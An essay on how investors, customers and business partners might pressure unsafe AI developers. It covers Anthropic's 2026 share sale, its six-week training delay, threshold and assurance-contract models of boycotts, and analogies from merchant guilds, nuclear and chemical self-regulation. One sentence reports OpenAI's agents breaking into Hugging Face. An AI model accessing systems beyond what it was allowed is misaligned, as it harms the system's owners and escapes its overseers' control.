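However, shareholders could use their votes to demand less safety as well as more. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the arrangement could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns. The arrangement also guards against a problem in Broccardo and colleagues' analysis, in which a selfish bidder buys a company that has chosen to be careful and reverses that choice for profit, because a bidder for Anthropic would need the founders' agreement.

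The trust could do some of what a shareholder vote does in theory. Its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, so they have less reason than shareholders to put profit first. But investors can't easily judge how firmly it would act. The agreement governing the trust isn't public, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post from shortly before the filing. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended. A shareholder who wants Anthropic to be safer therefore has to rely on the trustees and founders wanting it too.

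### The campaign against Anthropic's share sale

With so little say over Anthropic, critics tried to damage its reputation before its shares began trading. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". By November 24 it had more than 1,000 signatures, according to the organisers' newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

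The organisers mainly accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build AI systems that improve themselves while warning about such systems. According to Constantin (2026), *‘Not a safe AI company’*, they add that the company presents this work to investors as a core advantage. They also object that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. In their view, Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and public support that its conduct doesn't justify.

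The signatories include people who want AI development to stop and others who want it to go as fast as possible. Oliver Hart, who co-wrote *Exit versus Voice*, signed, and so did Rutger Bregman, who had supported the ChatGPT boycott. Some signatories work for other AI companies and might benefit if Anthropic lost business, but that doesn't apply to the many academics on the list.

The Future of Life Institute condemned Anthropic on the same day, in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The institute's safety index had ranked the company first that summer. The two judgements are compatible, since a C+ can be the best grade in the industry and still be a poor one. But an investor who follows the institute's work could take it as a reason either to prefer Anthropic to its competitors or to avoid the company.

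Anthropic had answered similar criticism in September, when one of its researchers resigned over safety. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the company said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. It cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the organisers say it weakened in February. This answer supports the claim that Anthropic takes more precautions than its rivals, but doesn't show whether those precautions are enough.

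### Did investors notice?

There is no sign that the statement raised Anthropic's cost of capital. The company had enlarged the offering (The Irish Times, *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing*, 2026) and sold the shares at $83. They opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $97.17, 17 percent above the offering price, which valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion (The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). American share indexes hit seven-month lows the same day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The banks running the sale also used their full option to buy more shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion (Anthropic 2026).

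These figures can't rule out a small effect, because Anthropic had no public share price before the statement, and the shares might have risen 20 percent without it. Investors also learned little from the statement, because the February policy change was public and Anthropic had warned of catastrophe in its prospectus. The statement didn't explicitly ask anyone to refuse the shares, either. Some buyers may have taken the central accusation as good news, since a company that builds self-improving AI first could become enormously profitable.

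The statement may harm Anthropic more in other ways. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. If researchers who care about safety stop wanting to work there, Anthropic could lose talent that investors can't easily replace.

Anthropic broke the record that SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, set in June by raising about $75 billion. The safety index grade of Grok's developer, xAI, fell from a D to an F in the summer edition. So within five months, the owner of one of the worst-rated developers and then the best-rated developer each set the record for the largest share sale in history.

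A D grade didn't keep SpaceX from raising tens of billions of dollars in the two sales. The sales don't show whether a better grade would have earned it a higher price. They are also a poor test of whether investors care about AI safety, because investors were also investing in its rocket and satellite businesses.

### Conditions before the money arrives

Investors have the most influence before they invest. A fund considering a private round could insist on an independent safety audit, as lenders insist on audited accounts, or ask for a right to sell its shares back if the developer abandons its safety framework. Brundage and colleagues want investors to help pay for public assessments of how good the auditors are, which would make it harder for a developer to meet the audit requirement with a superficial check.

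A single fund that asked for this would risk losing its place in the funding round. Alongside its public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares to seven suppliers, including Nvidia, Google and an arm of TSMC, so it had willing buyers besides ordinary investment funds. Many funds could make the demand together, but similar alliances of investors and banks on climate have largely collapsed.

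## Why does nobody want to be the first to refuse business?

A customer who acts alone is in much the same position as a single fund that asks for an audit. A simple game with ten customers shows why each might wait.

### Ten customers and one unsafe developer

Suppose ten large customers buy from an unsafe AI developer. Refusing to deal with it costs a customer 2, for example because the alternative supplier charges more. If at least six refuse, the developer reforms, which is worth 5 to each of the ten, including those that kept buying. The table shows what a single customer gets.

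| Other customers who refuse | If it refuses | If it keeps dealing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 to 9 | 3 | 5 |

A customer that refuses alone gets −2. The sixth to refuse gets 3, and would get 0 by staying because the developer wouldn't reform. A seventh would get 3 by refusing but 5 by staying.

Two outcomes are therefore stable, meaning that no customer can gain by changing only its own decision. Either nobody refuses and everyone gets 0, or exactly six refuse, and those six get 3 each while the other four get 5 each.

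All ten customers prefer the second outcome, but each will refuse only if it expects exactly five others to do so. Talking to each other would help with this coordination problem. But each customer would also rather free-ride as one of the four that don't refuse. There are 210 ways to choose the six that do, and each customer will argue for one that leaves it out.

The order of decisions matters too. Suppose the customers announce their choices one at a time and can't change them later. The first four keep dealing, because they know the last six will then have to refuse or lose the reform. Each of those six refuses, since it gets 3 by refusing and nothing otherwise. Real markets have no last turn, so every customer can keep hoping that another will act.

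### When nobody knows how many it takes

Customers rarely know how many refusals would make a developer change. In this game, a customer loses 2 by refusing and gains 5 if the developer changes, so refusing is worthwhile only if the chance that one more refusal would cause the change is above 40 percent.

Suppose the customers think that the developer would give in to five, six or seven refusals, with each number equally likely. However many others refuse, the chance that one more refusal makes the developer give in is never above a third. Each customer therefore keeps doing business with the developer, and the only stable outcome is that nobody refuses. If the customers could narrow the number down to six or seven, the chance would be one half, and a boycott by seven customers could last.

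Uncertainty about the other customers similarly discourages refusal. Suppose everyone knows that the developer will give in to six refusals, but each of the other nine customers decides independently and refuses with the same probability. A customer's own refusal changes the outcome only if exactly five others refuse. The chance of that is at most 26 percent, so waiting is always better. A customer who waits can also see what the others do and still join later.

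Uncertainty deters customers less when they gain more from reform. If each customer gained 10 instead of 5, a 20 percent chance that its refusal would be decisive would be enough to justify refusing. But most catastrophic risks are externalities, so a self-interested customer may gain much less than 5 from reducing them.

### Who would punish the customers that stay?

A penalty of more than 2 on customers that keep dealing would make full participation stable. If nine customers refuse and the penalty is 2.5, the tenth gets 3 by refusing and 2.5 by dealing. If the penalty applies no matter how few customers refuse, the first customer also has a reason to refuse, since it loses 2 by refusing alone and 2.5 by dealing.

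However, someone has to find out who is still dealing and punish them, perhaps by criticising them publicly or withholding orders. Suppose this would cost 1, and any of the nine customers that refused could do it. Each would rather leave it to one of the others, which would make it a second-order free rider. Punishing those who fail to punish doesn't solve the problem, because somebody would have to bear the cost of that too.

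A threat to refuse business costs little if everyone believes it, because nobody has to carry it out. But customers will believe it only if somebody has a reason to carry it out.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) cites the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn's point that what people want to do themselves can differ from what they want others to do. A customer could therefore sincerely call for a boycott, and even criticise companies that ignore it, while keeping its own contract.

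One solution is to make everyone pay for enforcement. Mark, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a self-regulatory body for AI developers, modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. Member firms would fund it through a compulsory fee, so none could free-ride on the cost of enforcement. Each would have a seat on the board, and a government agency would supervise the body. Mark acknowledges the concern that the industry might capture it. The proposal covers developers' safety tests, not their customers' purchases. For customers, the nearest equivalent may be a large buyer that writes the requirement into its contracts, as the Pentagon did with its clauses on supply-chain risk.

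### Norms and tipping points

A norm can make punishment easier, because disapproval may take no more than an awkward question at an industry meeting. Suppose each customer that refuses disapproves of those that don't, and each one's disapproval lowers their payoff by 0.5. Once five customers refuse, the others lose 2.5 by holding out and would rather refuse too. The stable outcome in which exactly six refuse is replaced by one in which all ten do. Nobody refusing is also stable, because then nobody disapproves. The norm removes the free riding, but the coordination problem remains because the first few customers still lose by refusing.

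Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modeled situations of this kind by giving each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person finds it worthwhile to act. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first person acts unprompted, which is enough for the second, and so on until all 100 have acted. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person acts and nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, so an observer who sees a lone customer refuse can't conclude that the others don't care.

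The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow a norm when they believe both that others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that others think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation). When the two conflicted in a money-sharing experiment by Bicchieri and Erte Xiao, people's choices were influenced more by what they thought others did. Open letters about unsafe AI mainly affect normative expectations, so a purchasing manager who reads one but sees every competitor still buying may well keep buying too.

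In standard economic theory, it takes 51 percent of a group to overturn an established convention, according to Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*. Damon Centola and colleagues tested this in 2018 with ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. Members met in random pairs, looked at a photograph of a face and earned money if they chose the same name for it. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who always insisted on a different one. These newcomers failed when they made up less than about 25 percent of the group, but above that level the rest switched to their name, and in one group a single extra person was enough to turn failure into success.

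In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) studied groups whose members lost by acting differently from the others. Participants' preferences gradually shifted until a norm that had once suited the group harmed it. A threshold model correctly predicted, for 96 percent of the groups, whether the norm would change. When participants could choose the penalty for nonconformity, they set it too high and trapped themselves in the harmful norm. The people who started a change tended to tolerate risk better and to dislike conforming more. Helping participants reach a common understanding of the benefits of change enabled most groups to abandon the old norm.

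Neither experiment shows that campaigners need only a quarter of an AI developer's customers. In Centola's groups, everyone wanted to match everyone else and had no reason to prefer one name over another. A customer that refuses an unsafe developer loses something even if the others also refuse, and may do better by continuing to buy while they refuse. If three of the ten customers in the game refused, they would make up more than a quarter, but without a norm each would lose 2. The results apply better once disapproval is strong enough to make free riding unattractive.

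### What would make a partner more willing?

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. They wrote about developers deciding whether to invest in safety, but the same reasoning applies to their business partners. Take two cloud providers, each deciding whether to refuse an unsafe developer. A provider should refuse if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

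where p is the chance it gives to the other refusing. The payoffs are a if both refuse, b if it refuses alone, c if it keeps dealing while the other refuses, and d if both keep dealing.

If a is 4, b is −6, c is 2 and d is 0, each provider needs to be more than 75 percent sure that the other will refuse. The first factor, trust, means a higher p. The table shows how the other four reduce the trust needed.

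| Factor | Example | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Payoffs as above | 75% |
| Shared upside | Both refusing is worth 6 instead of 4 | 60% |
| Low exposure | Refusing alone costs 2 instead of 6 | 50% |
| Low advantage | Dealing while the other refuses is worth 1 instead of 2 | 67% |
| Shared downside | Both dealing costs each provider 2 instead of nothing | 67% |

If dealing while the other refuses were worth 5, however, trust would not be enough, because a provider would take the contract even if it were certain that its rival would refuse.

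Exposure may be the easiest factor to change. A provider could ask for an independent audit before renewing a contract, which would probably cost much less than cutting the developer off. An assurance contract, which binds each party only if enough others sign, would also spare the provider from having to act alone.

Trust can grow or collapse quickly, because a company has more reason to trust another that has shown trust in it, and less reason after a visible breach. Companies that expect to deal with each other for years therefore have a reason to cooperate early. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid AI progress would weaken this incentive, because the companies might not have many more dealings with each other.

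### Who loses least by going first?

An insurer probably does want to be the first to refuse a careless developer, because doing so spares it future claims even if nobody else refuses. So far, though, insurers have mostly excluded large AI risks from coverage for all developers.

Business customers that keep a second supplier ready also lose little. If four of the ten customers in the game refused at no cost, only two of the other six would have to join them. A chip maker with more orders than it can fill might also lose little, because another buyer would take the chips.

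The large cloud providers have far more to lose, at least in Anthropic's case, because refusing its business would risk both its guaranteed payments and the value of their shares in it. The partners best able to stop a developer are therefore often among the least likely to refuse first.

Lenders might hesitate to withdraw first but follow quickly once others do. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists bank runs among the economist Thomas Schelling's examples of behaviour that depends on how many others join in. If several partners abandoned a developer and it seemed likely to run out of money, each lender would want to withdraw before the others. That could make a sanction powerful, but lenders would be responding to the risk of bankruptcy, and might abandon a careful developer in financial trouble just as quickly.

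Andreoni and colleagues' finding about risk tolerance suggests that a campaign might do better to approach a company with an independent-minded owner than a more cautious company with slightly less to lose.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

A developer that slows down alone faces a similar problem. When Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge to pause, it questioned, in a statement Mark quotes, whether such commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down by itself.

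On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the initial stage of training. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches human intentions. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety projects.

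Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The rest of the world may gain very little time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low, but notes that Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The estimate measures only time, so it leaves out any benefit from better security or alignment.

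Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on better ones, which could matter more. The group projects that keeping this up throughout the coming period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei wants legislation to set a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, which the group expects would gain about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports that the same group's model gave a four-month delay to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Research would continue during each wait with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly less capable.

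Anthropic may give up less than it seems to. Askell and colleagues point out that companies entering a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, which sometimes outweighs the advantage of being first. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Competitors have little reason to match a sacrifice they can't verify. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and these evaluators might be able to settle such doubts.

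Another reader explained why a developer might refuse to stop altogether. If AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well when your company builds it quickly, but only 60 percent when a rival does, stopping alone lowers the odds of a good outcome. Every developer that trusts itself more than its rivals can make the same argument, so all of them keep going.

OpenAI had already paused much of its model development for two weeks in August, to strengthen its defences after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, Altman told staff that the company could slow down alongside other developers, though some might not agree to, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down puts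 them at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI called for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day that Anthropic announced its delay. Both companies have shown that they will pause alone for a few weeks, but they want their competitors bound by the same rules before they do much more.

### What a first mover can gain

Amodei argues that acting responsibly can attract people and so lead competitors to do the same, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media.

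Amodei has an obvious interest in this account and gives no figures. Still, Claude gained users in March 2026 after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and investors didn't seem to mind the training delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, ABC News reports, although one day's price can reflect many other things. In Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman accepts that focusing on safety requires a sacrifice but considers it worth making to maintain confidence in American developers. That confidence would also benefit his competitors, so each company has less reason to make the sacrifice than if it could keep the whole benefit.

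Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect on recruitment but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters. He also objects that Anthropic encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. Amodei accepts part of this criticism. He writes that a leading company has more influence over others, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

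Business partners could also gain by moving first. A hospital that refuses an unsafe developer might attract patients who value its caution, but that advantage shrinks as other hospitals do the same. Suppose refusing costs each customer in the game 2, and those who refuse share extra business worth 6 in total. One customer refusing alone would get all 6, and two would get 3 each. Three would get 2 each and only break even, so the boycott stalls before six customers join.

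Disapproval, by contrast, is weakest at the start and grows as more customers refuse. If each refusal again costs those who keep dealing 0.5, the fourth customer to refuse gains 1.5 in extra business and avoids a penalty of 1.5, which together exceed the cost of 2. The same is true of every later customer, so all ten end up refusing. But this requires the hospital's patients to know which AI developer it uses, and few ever ask.

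## How have other industries made such sanctions work?

Medieval merchants also had to decide whether to turn away traders who had cheated others, and they often didn't know who had cheated. Utilities, chemical companies and electronics makers have since faced similar choices. The methods they tried differ mainly in who had a reason to carry out the punishment.

### Paying to check a trader's record

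*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models the law merchant, a body of commercial law that private judges applied before European states could enforce contracts over long distances. In the model, no two traders meet twice. Both traders in a deal earn 1 if they are both honest and nothing if they both cheat, but a trader who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1.

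When traders know nothing about each other's past, they all cheat. If everyone knew everything, a boycott of cheats would keep traders honest, but spreading that much news through a large community would cost too much. The judge in the model only has to keep a list of traders who owe compensation. Each deal goes through five steps:

1. Each trader can pay the judge to find out whether the other is on the list.
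2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. The victim of a cheat can pay to bring a complaint, but only if he checked his partner's record first.
4. The judge orders a proven cheat to pay compensation.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. The judge can't force him, but adds him to the list if he refuses.

A trader who doesn't check whether his partner is on the list can't complain later, so the partner can safely cheat him. Traders therefore check to protect themselves, which also helps enforce the boycott. Self-interest also leads them to refuse to deal with anyone on the list, because a listed trader has already lost his future business and has nothing more to lose by cheating again.

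The system works if

(1 − Q) × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of (α − 1) and f(C)

where Q is the cost of checking, δ is the value of the next deal relative to the present one, α is what a trader earns by cheating an honest partner, J is the compensation and C is the cost of complaining. The function f gives the cost to a cheat of handing over a given sum, including anything he loses in selling his assets. The left side is the value of staying in business.

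In Milgrom and colleagues' most demanding example, cheating earns 7, which is 6 more than honest trade. Checking costs a third, complaining costs 3, and half of the cheat's assets are lost in the transfer to the victim. Compensation of 3 just covers the victim's complaint, and paying it costs the cheat 6, which cancels his gain. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, future honest trade is also worth 6, so he gains nothing by refusing to pay. If δ were 0.8, future trade would be worth only 2.7, so he would keep the money and leave.

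As long as the threat works, nobody cheats and nobody has to complain, so traders pay only for checking. The judge could still demand bribes from honest traders by threatening to damage their reputations. Milgrom and colleagues show that the system can survive some threats of this kind, because a judge who wants to stay in business must protect his own reputation too.

The model was partly inspired by the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade in the 13th century. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, object that public courts enforced contracts there. By the 1260s the count's fair-wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. When a toll-keeper from Artois locked up a merchant on his way to the fairs in the 1280s, the wardens threatened to exclude every citizen of Artois. This was a threat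 of a boycott, but a government made it. The model shows how a private system could work, but Edwards and Ogilvie give good reason to doubt that Champagne had one.

### Guilds that punished embargo breakers

Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, study rulers who robbed foreign merchants or failed to protect them. A ruler lost little tax revenue if a single merchant stayed away in protest. An embargo by all the merchants would hurt him, but it would also make any merchant who still came more valuable, giving him good reason to offer embargo breakers special terms. Merchants therefore needed an organisation that could punish members who broke an embargo.

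*Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* uses the dealings between German merchants and Bruges to show how much a merchant organisation's control over its members mattered. In 1280 the Germans and most other foreign merchants moved their trade to Aardenburg because Bruges kept violating their privileges. They returned two years later with a new agreement. Bruges respected the rights of the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but ignored its promises to the Germans, whose local office could not control merchants back home.

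In 1284 a group of German towns stopped food exports to Norway after Norwegians pillaged a German ship. They posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers, and Norway gave in after a famine. Merchants from Bremen refused to take part, so the other towns shut them out of every German trading office abroad. In 1307 the Germans imposed an embargo on Bruges without other foreign merchants joining, and the city kept the agreements that followed. During another embargo in 1358, Bruges tried to win over Cologne with special privileges. Defectors by then faced permanent exclusion from the Hansa, the league of German trading towns, and Cologne turned the offer down.

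Guilds in many towns also had power over their members because only members could sell goods there freely, which made expulsion expensive. Under Flemish rules of 1240, a merchant who broke a ban could not sell, lodge or eat with the others, and anyone who ignored his exclusion was fined five shillings. The fine was meant to deter second-order free riders, who would otherwise have left the shunning to somebody else.

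The ten customers in the previous section could copy this by forming a club that expelled anyone who kept dealing with the unsafe developer. If membership were worth more to each of them than the 2 they would lose by refusing, all ten would refuse. Von der Fehr and Harbord argue in *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds* that guilds needed less force than this. In their model, demanding compensation from the ruler makes it worthwhile for each merchant to keep to the boycott.

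However, guild members were defending their own goods and lives, whereas a club of AI customers would often ask its members to make sacrifices for strangers.

### When one firm's accident harms them all

Competitors have a reason to police each other if the public can't tell them apart. In 1984 a leak at Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Only people who lived near a plant distinguished one company from another.

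In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King treat a shared reputation as common land, which one careless user can spoil for the rest. They found that an accident at one American chemical company did more harm to other companies after a major crisis, and less after the industry set up a body to regulate itself.

Suppose an accident at any one of five AI developers would cost the group $1 billion in lost business, shared equally. One of them could spend $30 million to make an accident ten percentage points less likely. The precaution would save the group $100 million on average but the developer only $20 million, so the developer won't pay for it alone. The other four would save $80 million between them, so they have good reason to press the developer to act, or even to share the cost. In an industry of 100 companies, each would save only $1 million and might not bother to do either.

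A shared reputation can also tempt an industry to improve its image instead of its conduct. King and Lenox point out that a chemical company's pollution hurts other companies only through public opinion, so a trade association can protect its members by changing what the public thinks. A village that overfishes has no such option, because it will run out of fish whatever outsiders believe.

### Grades that only chief executives hear

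After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American utilities feared that another bad accident could ruin them all. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry.

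At that time INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors. The others came from utilities other than the one under inspection, either on loan for up to two years or just for that inspection. The team spent two weeks at the site, and INPO graded it from 1 (best) to 5.

Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of the 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or a 4. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. At the dinner for all the guests, INPO named only the plants with a 1, an honour that a former executive compared to an Academy Award.

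INPO kept the grades from the public but shared them with the utilities' mutual insurer. The insurer charged lower premiums to sites with top grades. It also required every policyholder to belong to INPO or prove that it had equivalent oversight, and no utility had ever left INPO.

INPO also told the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, about serious problems at particular plants. From December 1984 its inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including staff asleep on the job. More inspections and stern letters didn't resolve their concerns. The regulator then ordered the plant to shut down, an INPO panel condemned the company's plan for reopening it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

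Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the following decades, but the decline can't all be attributed to INPO, because the regulator and the insurers were inspecting the same plants. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) describes a 1998 MIT model in which INPO's work reduced unexpected shutdowns and increased the time plants ran at full output. An INPO executive told Camacho that even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so utilities had a commercial reason to follow much of INPO's advice.

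The utilities fund and oversee INPO, but also give it the authority to pressure them. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls this arrangement unique. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial and said that some inspections weren't rigorous enough.

INPO also operated in unusually favourable conditions. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in detail and noted that it covered few companies, that regulation limited competition between them, and that the federal regulator was a "gorilla in the closet" that could punish offenders.

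INPO, which has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*), now has to adapt to a changing industry. Every American utility with a nuclear plant still belongs, but Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot scheme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one start-up said it was too early to commit. The regulator plans to carry out fewer inspections, partly because its chair considers the industry's safety culture extremely robust. It would therefore rely more on the industry's own safety efforts just as companies outside INPO prepare to start reactors.

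### Responsible Care without penalties

American chemical companies tried self-regulation with much weaker enforcement. In 1989 their trade association required members to adopt Responsible Care, a programme of six codes and more than 100 management practices. One code called for an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no numerical target. Each company assessed its own progress, and no outsider had to verify it. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox did their study, the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

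King and Lenox used federal toxic-emissions records from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit each year, and measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below that level. In 1990 the programme had 130 members in the sample. These members were larger and better known than other chemical companies, and they polluted more than others in the same line of business.

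Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, so they warn against concluding that membership did harm, but they also found no sign that it helped. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in this period, so a member could truthfully report great progress while doing no better than its competitors.

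*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), a later study, reached a harsher conclusion, estimating that Responsible Care raised pollution at members' plants by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. The study followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and adjusted statistically for the kinds of companies that choose to join.

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership in the programme reduced accidents. The programme may have worked for accidents and not for pollution because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

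The association made outside certification compulsory in 2005, but this seems to have changed little. In preliminary results, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that members' emissions fell relative to those of other plants. But members still polluted more, and the rate at which their emissions fell didn't measurably change compared with non-members. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, examined 1,136 facilities and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Certifiers can check only what a code requires, and the original pollution code didn't require plants to reach any particular level of emissions.

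The National Commission cites an analysis that attributes Responsible Care's success to leading executives who put pressure on laggards at industry meetings. The emissions data suggest that such pressure wasn't enough. INPO's executives also met in private, but they had the backing of an insurer that set premiums and a regulator that could close a plant.

Finance offers a starker example of self-policing without that kind of support. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The commission's chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

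### Auditing the smelters

Electronics makers faced criticism for using tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from mines that financed armed groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A phone company can't easily trace metal through many layers of suppliers to thousands of small mines. But nearly all the ore has to pass through one of only a few hundred smelters and refineries worldwide.

A 2010 American law required listed companies to investigate and report whether these metals came from Congo or its neighbours. The electronics industry set up a programme that audits where smelters buy their ore and publishes a list of those that pass. A phone company can then tell its suppliers to use smelters on the list.

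The programme quickly covered most tantalum smelters, which depend heavily on electronics companies. It has had less influence over gold, most of which goes to jewellers and investors.

Passing an audit shows where a smelter buys its ore, but not whether violence around the mines has fallen. Audits also miss harms they weren't designed to look for. The 2010 law, for example, doesn't cover cobalt. *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance* (Thomas, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that Congo accounts for more than 70 percent of the world's cobalt mining and that over 40,000 children work there. The paper argues that checks on AI systems largely ignore this kind of harm, which happens before anyone trains a model.

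### Promises that bind only if others sign

An assurance contract addresses the fear of acting alone. In the ten-customer game, each customer that refuses loses 2, and six refusals bring a reform worth 5 to everyone. The table compares a pledge that binds only if all ten sign with one that binds if at least six do, assuming that customers keep dealing with the developer unless bound.

| Other customers who sign | All ten needed: sign | All ten needed: don't sign | Six needed: sign | Six needed: don't sign |
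|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 to 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

If the boycott takes effect only when all ten customers sign, none of them can free-ride. Signing is never worse than staying out, and it is better if everyone else signs. But a single holdout stops the boycott, so the developer could keep all ten by offering one customer a discount worth slightly more than 3, much as Bruges hoped to do with Cologne.

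If a boycott pledge among ten customers needs only six signatures, it can go ahead despite four holdouts, but it also allows up to four free riders. Once six others have signed, a customer gets 5 by staying out and 3 by signing. Raising the requirement to eight would limit free riders to two, but three holdouts would then be enough to stop the boycott.

Even so, the six-signature pledge helps, because no customer can end up refusing alone and losing 2. If customers decide independently and each signs with a probability of about 56 percent, signing and staying out are equally attractive, so none has a reason to change its behaviour. At least six customers then sign about 54 percent of the time. Without the pledge, customers who decided this way always did better by waiting.

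An organiser could improve the odds by promising each signatory a small payment if fewer than six sign. When too few others have signed, a customer then earns more by signing than by staying out, so it is no longer stable for nobody to sign. If six sign, the organiser owes nothing. Four customers would still free-ride, and competition law might forbid the agreement.

### Which of these would suit AI?

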